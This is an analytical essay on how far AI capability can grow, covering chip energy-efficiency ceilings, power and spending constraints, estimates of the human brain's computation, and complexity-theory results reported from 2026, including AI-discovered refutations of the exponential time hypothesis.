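If efficiency has kept rising by 40% a year since October 2024, the best chips now have room to improve about 70-fold at 16 bits. The figure is larger at 4 bits because halving the length of the numbers should cut the energy of a multiplication to a quarter, but in real chips it has only doubled the speed. Designers may therefore still be able to gain some of the benefit of short numbers by building chips only for them.

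The Landauer ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule is about 25,000 times higher than the CMOS ceiling for the same 8-bit operation. Engineers would need a different kind of machine to exceed the CMOS ceiling. The CMOS estimate leaves out reversible circuits, signals carried by light, carbon nanotube wires and designs that compute inside the memory.

Even the lower ceiling leaves room for much more computation. A CMOS chip at the central limit, supplied with as much energy as the world used in 2021, could perform about 10^35 FLOP in a year. That is a billion times the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

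### Testing the forty-year claim

The table shows how many years it would take to reach each ceiling at the original Koomey rate, at a doubling every two years (40% a year), and at the slower rate since 2000.

| Room left | Doublings | Years at 1.57 each | Years at 2 each | Years at 2.6 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer limit, 10^6.5 | 22 | 34 | 43 | 56 |
| CMOS, high estimate, 1,000 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 26 |
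| CMOS, central estimate, 207 | 7.7 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| CMOS, low estimate, 50 | 5.6 | 9 | 11 | 15 |

Forty years is a reasonable estimate of the time to the Landauer limit, but it assumes that engineers replace CMOS without slowing progress. CMOS alone would reach its own limit in roughly fifteen to twenty years. The CMOS rows start from the H100 in 2022, so the central estimate puts that limit between 2037 and 2042 at the two more recent rates. Only the low estimate combined with a two-year doubling brings it forward to about 2033.

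Hardware is also unlikely to keep improving at a steady rate until it reaches the limit. The remaining gains depend on lower voltages and shorter wires, and Ho and colleagues cite an industry roadmap that projects transistor spacing will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

For the next few years, the rate of improvement matters more than either ceiling. Over five years, efficiency would rise by a factor of about four at the slower rate and six at the faster one. Physical laws would allow a larger increase.

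### Moving data

Some researchers think that progress will stop much sooner for reasons that the energy of a transistor doesn't capture. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers, who developed popular methods for running AI models on low-precision numbers, argues that digital hardware is already close to its limits. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do everything humans can, and Dettmers includes physical work.)

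Dettmers's main point is that a chip has to move data to where it computes. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with moving data, so memory takes up more and more of a chip. He thinks it would be easy to build a chip with far more capacity for arithmetic than present ones, but the memory could not supply data fast enough to make the extra capacity useful.

According to figures listed by Ho and colleagues, one 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 80 (5 per bit), more than 500 times as much. A chip can still be efficient if it uses each number hundreds of times before fetching the next. Training allows a lot of reuse, but generating text for one user does not, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each new token. Companies increase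 reuse by serving many users at once, which is why Dettmers thinks efficient services need a large user base.

The CMOS ceiling largely leaves out the energy used to move data to and from memory, because Ho and colleagues wanted an upper bound and based their wire lengths on the arithmetic unit alone. Unless memory traffic comes to use less energy, real systems will stop improving well below 207 times the H100's energy efficiency.

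Dettmers also claims that graphics chips reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as tensor cores, faster memory and number formats with fewer bits. He expects improvements in how companies connect chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. He argues that steady progress in AI needs exponentially more computation, and that without better chips it needs exponentially more money, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

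Within a week, Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply, which Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes. Fu accepts that the constraints are real but thinks developers waste most of their hardware's capacity. Recent training runs used only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and systems that answer users often use less than 10%. Fu also points out that 2025's models were trained on older chips, so their performance doesn't show what the newest clusters can do.

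Better utilization would help, but it is another gain that developers can make only once. Going from 20% to 100% would multiply useful computation by five, or a little over two doublings. The room may be smaller than that. One of Fu's examples is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, calculates its utilization at about 37%, which leaves a factor of 2.7 at most. Dettmers's argument also predicts some of this low utilization, since arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for data. Fu's case depends on whether better software can shorten that wait.

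Measurements show that chips are still improving, contrary to what Dettmers argues. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s and that Nvidia's latest generation keeps up the pace. The H100 cost six times as much as Nvidia's P100 from 2016 but did 17 times as much computation per dollar. Dettmers could reply that much of that gain came from tensor cores and shorter number formats, and he is right that the formats can't get much shorter. But the MTIA is more efficient than the H100 at the same precision.

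Memory and communication have improved too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported almost 80% more agent work than a year earlier. The estimate of agent capacity is based on an index of arithmetic, memory and the links between chips. If data movement had already stopped progress, agent capacity would have grown more slowly than arithmetic. Dettmers allowed for such gains until 2027, so his forecast that they will then run out could still be right.

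The two disagree less about what AI is good for. *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026) describes their January 2026 podcast debate, in which both recommended using AI agents. Dettmers had written that month that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He objects to the idea that a superintelligent AI could keep improving its own hardware, because developing and manufacturing better memory takes physical work that he thinks intelligence would not speed up.

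### Power, supply and money

Companies can also get more computation by buying more chips, and this currently matters more than efficiency. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the electrical power needed to run each year's new chips grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

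That growth can't continue for long without a much larger electricity supply. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of all AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Five years of growth at 1.8 times a year would raise that to more than 500 gigawatts, about the average electricity use of the whole United States today.

So far developers have found enough power. The record size for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI considers power less of a bottleneck than most people think. Developers could also spread one training run over many sites if no single site had enough electricity. Large projects still take time to build. OpenAI's Stargate sites should exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, but only 0.3 gigawatts were running in April 2026.

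Making AI chips more efficient saves less electricity than the improvement in the chips suggests, because they use only about 40% of the power in an AI data centre. If the chips used no power and everything else stayed the same, a data centre could do only 1.7 times as much work with the same electricity. In practice, cooling would also use less electricity because the chips would produce less heat, but further savings would require more efficient networks, storage and other processors.

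The supply of chips depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI thought was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Production has still grown quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips than in the quarter before, and the computing power of those shipments doubled, mostly because there were more chips.

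Money may run short before electricity does. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that this spending is quadrupling each year. Three more years at that rate would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $2.5 trillion, roughly a twelfth of the US economy. Dettmers's argument is stronger on spending than on chip design, because better chips offset only a small part of such growth.

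If spending levelled off, the computing power that companies buy each year would grow only as fast as performance per dollar. It would grow fourfold in five years, compared with nearly a hundredfold at the recent rate of 2.5 times a year.

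## The human brain as a yardstick

The human brain gives one measure of how much computation intelligence needs, which can't be inferred from the distance between present chips and the physical limits. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level performance is possible on very little power. If a computer can reproduce what neurons do with a feasible amount of computation, complexity limits could only restrict abilities beyond the human level.

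### How much computation the brain does

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on behalf of the funder Open Philanthropy. The report seeks a computer speed that would be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task, given the right software, though a lower speed might also be enough. Carlsmith's summary, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to counting the bricks in the only bridge across a river. The count shows that 100,000 bricks are enough to build such a bridge, but not how few would be enough.

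The method that Carlsmith trusts most counts the signals between neurons:

1. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, joined by 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses.
2. Each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second and sends a signal through its synapses each time. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second.
3. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to work out how a signal affects the neuron that receives it. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the effect is more complicated.
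4. The total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation. Carlsmith expects learning to fit within the same range and the brain's other signals, such as slow chemical ones, to add little. The range could be too low or too high. One very detailed model of a single neuron suggests 10^21 FLOP per second for the whole brain, while noise and redundancy among neurons suggest that a computer wouldn't need to model each one.

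Another method estimates the whole brain's computation by scaling up from a part whose job computers can already do. The image-recognition network EfficientNet-B2 uses about 10^9 FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 10^10 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's middle case assumes that fully matching human vision takes 100 times as much, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Carlsmith calls both assumptions "very made-up". They imply that the whole brain needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second.

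Carlsmith also briefly compared the speed at which the brain moves information with that of computers whose FLOP/s is known. The table lists the results.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP per second for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Signals between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, if it only detects edges and motion | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, from neural networks that predict its output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
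| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication, compared with a 2017-era graphics chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The Landauer limit sets a rough ceiling on the brain's computation. With 20 watts, the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which would allow 10^21 FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, or 10^19 with the multiplying circuits in present chips. The ceiling isn't strict, because the brain might compute in a way that erases far fewer bits than ordinary arithmetic does. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching the brain takes more computation than this, partly because the other methods give lower estimates.

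Carlsmith considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and sees a less than 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. At the H100's efficiency of 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule, 10^15 FLOP per second takes about 700 watts, or 35 times the brain's power. The comparison leaves out memory and the speed of access to it, which often limit AI systems and brain simulations more than arithmetic does.

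### From a lifetime of learning to the limits of software

Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP per image but took about 10^19 to train. The human counterpart of a training run is the learning that a person does while growing up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, so

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

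This is the usual figure for a lifetime's learning. Carlsmith's main range for the brain's speed would put it between 10^22 and 10^26. The figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before any individual began to learn.

Forethought used this figure to estimate how much software could still improve. In its February 2025 note, it assumed that GPT-6 would train on 10^29 FLOP, because that would make the increase from GPT-4 as large as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, people would learn with 100,000 times less computation, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought then added 4 to 12 orders for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, for a total of 9 to 17. The midpoint is about 13, not 12, though the difference is small compared with the range.

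In August 2025 Forethought itemised the gains beyond the brain:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more training data for a brain of this size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 to 10 times |
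| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination than language allows | 3 to 10 times |

Multiplying the low figures gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives 14. Forethought cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. It also assumed a smaller model of 10^28 FLOP and allowed 2 to 6 orders of magnitude for the gap to human learning, so its revised total was 6 to 16.

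The largest item comes from the rule that language models learn most efficiently from about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's 10^14 synapses as parameters and counts one piece of data per second of life, or 10^9 in total. Under the rule, the brain should have about 2 × 10^15 pieces of data, two million times as many as it gets. But a second of sight and sound could easily be worth more than one token. If it were worth a thousand, the shortfall would shrink to a factor of 2,000. The brain may also follow a different rule.

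Forethought admits that much of the list is guesswork and that the total would far exceed any gain on record. The computation needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by two orders of magnitude in three years, and Epoch AI found no examples of much larger gains.

### The same sum with 2026's training budgets

Models now train on much less computation than Forethought assumed. Kaplan gave a figure of under 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026, less than a thousandth of the 10^29 in the first estimate. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir_Nesov guessed about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's larger models, and about 1.5 × 10^27 for a model that Anthropic may start training in 2027. The table changes only the size of the training run and keeps Forethought's 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for gains beyond the brain.

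| Training computation (FLOP) | Gap to a human lifetime (orders of magnitude) | Total room in software (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^29, assumed in February 2025 | 5 | 9 to 17 |
| 10^28, assumed in August 2025 | 4 | 8 to 16 |
| 1.5 × 10^27, guess for a 2027 model | 3.2 | 7.2 to 15.2 |
| 3 × 10^26, guess for Fable 5.0 | 2.5 | 6.5 to 14.5 |
| 10^26, ceiling for most 2026 Claude models | 2 | 6 to 14 |

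With the revised 4 to 10 orders for gains beyond the brain, the last row would be 6 to 12.

Forethought's ceiling is still 4 to 12 orders of magnitude above human learning. The total is smaller only because the starting point has changed. If 2026's models are as capable as Forethought expected a 10^29-FLOP model to be, software has already covered three of the five orders between that model and the brain. If they are less capable, the comparison with a human lifetime understates the gap, which is more than two orders.

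Even the two orders of magnitude are uncertain, because the estimate for a human lifetime could be off by a factor of 100 either way. Present models would already learn as efficiently as people do if a lifetime took 10^26 FLOP, but would be four orders of magnitude less efficient if it took 10^22. The gains beyond the brain matter more to the result and are its least certain part. They made up 8 of the 13 orders of magnitude at the midpoint of the original estimate and make up 8 of the 10 now.

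For the next several years, the low end of the range matters most. At Epoch AI's rate of sixfold a year, 6 orders of magnitude would last nearly eight years, but at twice that pace (36-fold a year) they would run out in less than four. These times are also rough because Epoch AI measures how much less computation it takes to reach a fixed capability, while Forethought's list concerns how much more capability a fixed amount of computation could give.

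### Is the brain already near the limit?

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong post, that the brain is already close to the physical limits on energy efficiency. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had put it about six orders of magnitude away. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second supports Yudkowsky's figure. On the brain's 20 watts, that is 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, about 600,000 times below Forethought's Landauer ceiling. A gap that large would leave hardware much room to improve after AI matched the brain, but if Cannell is right, matching the brain would already use up most of the possible gains.

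Cannell's argument depends on three energy requirements that the simple Landauer calculation leaves out. First, a bit that holds only the minimum energy, about 0.02 electronvolts, is wrong almost half the time, and a reliable one needs about 1 electronvolt. Second, a synapse multiplies signals in analog form, which takes many charged particles, so Cannell estimates that the equivalent of one 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts. Third, signals lose energy along the wires that carry them.

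*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes all three. A device can recover part of the energy that represents a bit, so reliable computation doesn't have to dissipate more than the Landauer minimum. Multiplication doesn't have to be analog, and a digital 8-bit multiplication could in theory use less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any.

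Most of the dispute depends on which of these two figures for a multiplication is right. At 6,000 electronvolts each, 10^15 multiplications a second take about 1 watt, so a 20-watt brain would have little room to improve. At 0.32 electronvolts each, they take about 50 microwatts, and the brain uses 400,000 times that. The lower figure is probably too low for an ordinary multiplying circuit, which erases closer to 100 bits than 16, but even after correcting for that, the brain would use more than 10,000 times the power the multiplications need.

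The argument over wires led to a prize contest. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that one entry calculated the heat lost in a real 100-metre coaxial cable. If 1 watt of signal goes in, 0.094 watts come out, and in theory the cable could carry 160 billion bits a second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules (6 × 10^-17 joules) per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's supposed minimum of 10. A physical minimum would have to hold for a thick cable as well as for a wire on a chip. Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected to Cannell's picture of a wire as a row of tiny cells that copy a bit from one to the next. In a short wire the voltage rises everywhere at once, so no energy goes into copying. The organiser, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, concluded that Cannell's model was probably invalid.

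Cannell replied that the claim had always been about conventional computers, which throw away the energy in each bit, and agreed to say so more carefully. This narrower claim is more plausible. The central CMOS ceiling of about 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP per joule for 8-bit numbers is only 24 times the brain's efficiency on Carlsmith's central estimate. Ordinary chips may therefore never be much more than an order of magnitude more efficient than the brain, although Carlsmith's full range puts the ceiling anywhere from 2,400 times the brain's efficiency to a quarter of it.

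A limit on energy per operation matters for capability only if developers can't afford the energy. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* pointed out that birds fly very efficiently per calorie, but planes burn cheap fuel and get from New York to London much faster. Cannell estimated that 1,000 graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network at about 1 kilowatt each. That is 100 times the brain's power, but Cannell thought it hardly mattered, because human workers cost 10,000 to 100,000 times as much as the energy they use. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* assumed 20 kilowatts per system and calculated that the world's power supply could still run 250 million of them. The commenter said chip production is the current bottleneck.

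Cannell's view of software matters more for capability. Cannell thinks that the brain's learning methods are also close to the best possible, which would leave little room for better algorithms. If so, most of Forethought's 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain would disappear, and 2026's models would have only about two orders left. Cannell calls this argument "softer and less quantitative" than the one about hardware, and supports it mainly with successful predictions about deep learning.

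Another reader suggested why the brain might have missed better methods. A programmer who has to compute a sine in two clock cycles must store a huge table of answers. With 200 cycles, the programmer can calculate it using almost no memory. Neurons are slow, so brains could evolve only methods that finish in a few steps. Computers can use methods with many more steps, and the brain's efficiency is no evidence of how well those work.

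### The energy cost of a superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, go further than Cannell and argue that present computers could never supply enough computation for a superintelligence. They estimate the power it would need with the formula

power = brain's power × f × G × s

where f is how much more energy a computer uses than a brain for the same work, G is the number of people the system must outperform, and s is how far it must outperform them. They take 12 watts for the brain, 8 million people who plan and coordinate human affairs, and a factor of 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With f = 2.7 × 10^14, the result is about 8 × 10^22 watts. An optimistic version, with one person in place of 8 million and f a thousand times smaller, still needs 10^13 watts, about eight times the generating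 capacity of the United States.

The value of f comes from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain down to its molecules. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. Stiefel and Coggan treat this as 300,000 times slower than real time, but eight hours is about 30,000 seconds. Recalculating from their raw figures gives 7.8 × 10^13 joules per second of human brain activity, so f should be about 6.5 × 10^12, 40 times lower than their value. The main result is still impossibly large, but the optimistic one falls to 230 gigawatts, about a fifth of US capacity.

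Even the corrected f measures what it takes to simulate biology. Assuming the project's computer ran at full speed, simulating a human brain in real time would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP per second. That is about 60 times the number of bits that 20 watts could erase per second, so the brain can't be doing that much ordinary arithmetic. Stiefel and Coggan argue that a simpler design would still have to carry out the same amount of computation, but they rule out shortcuts from the start. Their conclusion therefore depends on an assumption about intelligence that the energy figures don't test.

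Carlsmith's estimate gives a very different result. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, H100 chips would need about 17 gigawatts to supply three times the computation of 8 million brains, or about 43 gigawatts with the rest of the data centre. AI data centres already had about 30 gigawatts of capacity in late 2025. If a brain needs 10^17 FLOP per second, the total rises to about 4 terawatts, more than three times US generating capacity, so energy could still limit how many such systems run at once.

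Training a model with 10^26 FLOP would take about 20 gigawatt-hours on H100s running at full efficiency, roughly 3,600 times the energy a brain uses in a billion seconds. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $2 million. The developer would pay this only once, however many times it copied the model.

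## What complexity theory proves and what it conjectures

The comparison with human learning leaves AI software between 6 and 14 orders of magnitude of room to improve. It can't show whether some tasks take a minimum number of steps that no software can avoid. Complexity theorists try to prove such minimums, but for most important problems they have only conjectures. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems refuted several of those conjectures, including the one JoshuaZ relied on.

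### Solving and checking

Complexity theorists usually judge an algorithm by its worst case, the largest number of steps it takes on any input of size n. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that its worst case grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if, whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence lets an algorithm confirm it in polynomial time. One example is whether a map has a route shorter than 1,000 kilometres that passes through all its towns. Finding such a route may take a very long time, but adding up its length is quick.

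The standard example is 3-SAT. The input is a list of clauses with three terms each, such as "A or B or not C", built from n variables that can each be true or false. The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Checking one choice takes a single pass through the list, but there are 2^n choices.

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would prove that P equals NP.

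Any algorithm for a problem sets an upper bound on the steps the problem needs. A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm of a stated kind needs at least a certain number of steps. Lower bounds are much harder to find because they have to cover methods nobody has thought of. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) illustrates how little theorists can prove. They could separate P from NP by showing that some problem in NP needs logic circuits whose size grows faster than any power of the input length n. But nobody has yet shown that any problem in NP needs circuits that grow even slightly faster than n.

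### The exponential time hypothesis

Even a proof that P and NP differ would say little about running times. It would show that NP-hard problems take more than polynomial time, but there is a wide range of growth rates between polynomial and 2^n. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi therefore proposed a stronger assumption in 1999. Lance Fortnow defines it, along with a later and stricter version, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity:

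- The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps.
- The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, the same problem with k terms in each clause. It holds that for every ε > 0 there is a k for which no algorithm finishes within 2^((1−ε)n) steps. As clauses get longer, trying every combination would become nearly the best possible method.

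Both are false. In late October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, in about

2^(C × n log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c. That refutes ETH, and SETH falls with it because SETH implies ETH. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which one of its internal research models had discovered. Both companies' proofs have versions that a computer has checked in the proof language Lean. A month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler argument.

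The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would still be 0.97n at a million variables, and it would fall to 0.31n only at 2^1024 variables, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the algorithm tries all the combinations on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input, so the algorithm doesn't help anyone solve an actual formula faster than before.

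The refutation affects JoshuaZ's two examples differently. Memory management involves colouring a graph with a fixed number of colours, one for each storage slot in the processor. With 16 slots, four true-or-false variables are enough to record which slot an item gets, and clauses of eight terms can forbid two conflicting items from sharing a slot. This turns n items into a formula with 4n variables, so the new algorithm also colours such graphs in less than exponential time. A natural translation of the travelling salesman problem needs more variables, one for each stop at each position in the route. A route with 50 stops needs 2,500 variables, and an algorithm that is subexponential in the number of variables can still take far more than 2^50 steps. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for travelling salesman still take roughly 2^n steps. The best algorithms for subset sum, which asks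 whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, take about 2^(n/2).

Conjectures about easier problems were disproved in the same month. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n whole numbers add up to zero, and theorists believed that solving it takes about n^2 steps. They believed that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n^3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents algorithms that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, based on a proof by an Anthropic model. For a billion numbers, and ignoring constant factors, the new 3SUM algorithm reduces the number of steps by less than 2%. By 11 October the tracking site Big O Speedrun listed a 3SUM exponent of 1.962, which would reduce it by a factor of 2.2.

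These failures affect how much to trust the remaining conjectures. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published a note he had written two years earlier on why he believed each conjecture. For 3SUM, shortest paths and ETH, his main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. He also believed P ≠ NP because a fast algorithm for SAT would solve every other problem in NP, a reason he found more convincing and which still holds. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97% to 95% after the refutation of ETH.

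Gasarch suggests replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) with the weaker claim that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. The new algorithm doesn't come close to refuting this claim. But with c = 0.5, the claim would rule out only algorithms that solve a 10,000-variable formula in 2^100 steps, whereas ETH had suggested that the number of steps needed was 2 to the power of some fraction of 10,000.

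The table shows where the main claims stood in early December 2026.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Multiplying matrices takes about n^2.25 operations and no fewer | Proved |
| Computing the permanent takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications (VP ≠ VNP) | Proved |
| For many optimization problems, even a slightly better approximation is NP-hard (a consequence of the Unique Games Conjecture) | Proved |
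| P ≠ NP | Conjectured |
| Finding a pair of orthogonal vectors takes about n^2 steps | Conjectured |
| Travelling salesman takes about 2^n steps | Unknown, but no faster algorithm exists yet |
| Some problem in NP needs circuits that grow faster than n | Unknown |
| ETH and SETH | Refuted |
| 3SUM takes about n^2 steps, and shortest paths between all pairs about n^3 | Refuted |

### How close is a proof that P ≠ NP?

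The result on the permanent is the closest anyone has come to separating P from NP. The permanent of an n × n grid of numbers is the sum of all products formed by multiplying n of its numbers, one from each row and one from each column. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half the products. The minus signs allow shortcuts that let computers find determinants in polynomial time, but the best known methods for the permanent take about 2^n steps.

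In 1979 Leslie Valiant asked whether this difference is real for algebraic circuits, which only add and multiply. VP is roughly the class of polynomials that such circuits can compute at polynomial size. VNP also includes sums of exponentially many terms from VP, and the permanent is among its hardest members. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic proved that the two classes differ, and OpenAI also proved it later that day. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs size at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)), which grows faster than any power of n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3.

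This bound is still far from exponential. If c were 1, the bound for a 1,000 × 1,000 grid would be about 3 million operations, or three for each number in the grid. The best known method takes about 2^1000 operations.

Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the result doesn't settle P versus NP because ordinary computers can inspect and compare individual bits, which may make them much more powerful than circuits that only add and multiply. One sign of the difference is that a computer can test whether an algebraic circuit always gives zero by feeding it a few random numbers, whereas the matching question for logic circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is NP-complete even for very simple circuits. Fortnow concludes that P versus NP "remains far out of reach for man or machine".

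Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP to 96% after the two proofs. A day later, in a post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that for the first time he felt "in my bones" that a proof "is not far". By then OpenAI had also proved its lower bound for matrix multiplication, which Aaronson had never expected to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

Fortnow judges by the techniques that exist now, and Aaronson by how fast AI has been finding new ones. Both could be right, since a proof may need a method that nobody has yet and an AI may find one soon. Whether P equals NP matters less for forecasts of AI progress than the fame of the question suggests. A proof of P ≠ NP might give a bound as weak as the one for the permanent, which would rule out almost nothing at practical sizes, and a proof that P = NP might come with an algorithm too slow to use, such as one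 that takes n^100 steps.

### The room for software gains

The link between complexity theory and software-only improvement is a ratio. For any fixed task,

room for gain = present cost / least possible cost

where both costs count steps. If the best program takes a million steps and no program can take fewer than a thousand, better software can save at most a factor of a thousand. Usually nobody knows the least possible cost, but a lower bound puts a floor under it and so a cap on the ratio.

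Some well-studied problems leave little room for faster algorithms. Any algorithm that finds the shortest network connecting a set of points has to read the list of possible links, so its number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the list. Aaronson reports that Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song have now matched that rate with a deterministic algorithm, and that most of its ideas came from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Further work can reduce the number of steps only by a constant factor. The older method was slower by a factor that never exceeds about 4 on any input that could exist.

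The Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies, has a little more room for improvement. The standard method dates from the 1960s and takes about N log N operations for N data points. OpenAI proved in November that the least possible number grows roughly as N√(log N), at least for circuits built from linear operations. With a million data points, log N is about 20, so the gap between the two is roughly a factor of 4.5, ignoring constant factors.

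Proofs give tight caps on speedups mainly where programs are already fast. For hard problems, the ratio of the best known step count to the proven lower bound is nearly useless as a cap. Solving travelling salesman exactly for 50 stops takes about 2^50, or 10^15, steps with the best known methods. An algorithm must at least read the 1,225 distances between the stops, and this obvious lower bound caps the possible speedup at about a trillionfold. Most theorists would be astonished if anyone achieved a tenth of that, but they can't rule it out.

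Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguishes improvements within a complexity class from fundamental ones that move a task to an easier class. Improvements within a class run out quickly. In Yampolskiy's example, a program that speeds up other programs might gain 20% the first time it is applied to its own code, 3% the second time, and nothing after a few more rounds.

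The ratio also assumes that the task stays the same. If a company can get what it wants from an easier task, a lower bound on the original task doesn't limit the company.

### Hard problems in AI development

JoshuaZ argued that self-improvement is limited because the work consists of NP-hard problems, including circuit layout, memory management and inductive inference, which means learning general rules from examples. Another commenter had argued that induction matters more to progress than all other mathematical problems, and that people had been getting better at it for a long time. JoshuaZ answered that many forms of induction are NP-hard. One is finding the smallest finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of internal states, that correctly classifies a given set of examples.

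This doesn't apply to AI training, because developers adjust a network's parameters step by step until its predictions are good enough. They don't look for the smallest network that fits the data, or the one that fits it best. Computers also already solve many large practical cases of NP-hard problems. If this did apply to training, it would be the most important of the three examples, because training a model is a kind of induction.

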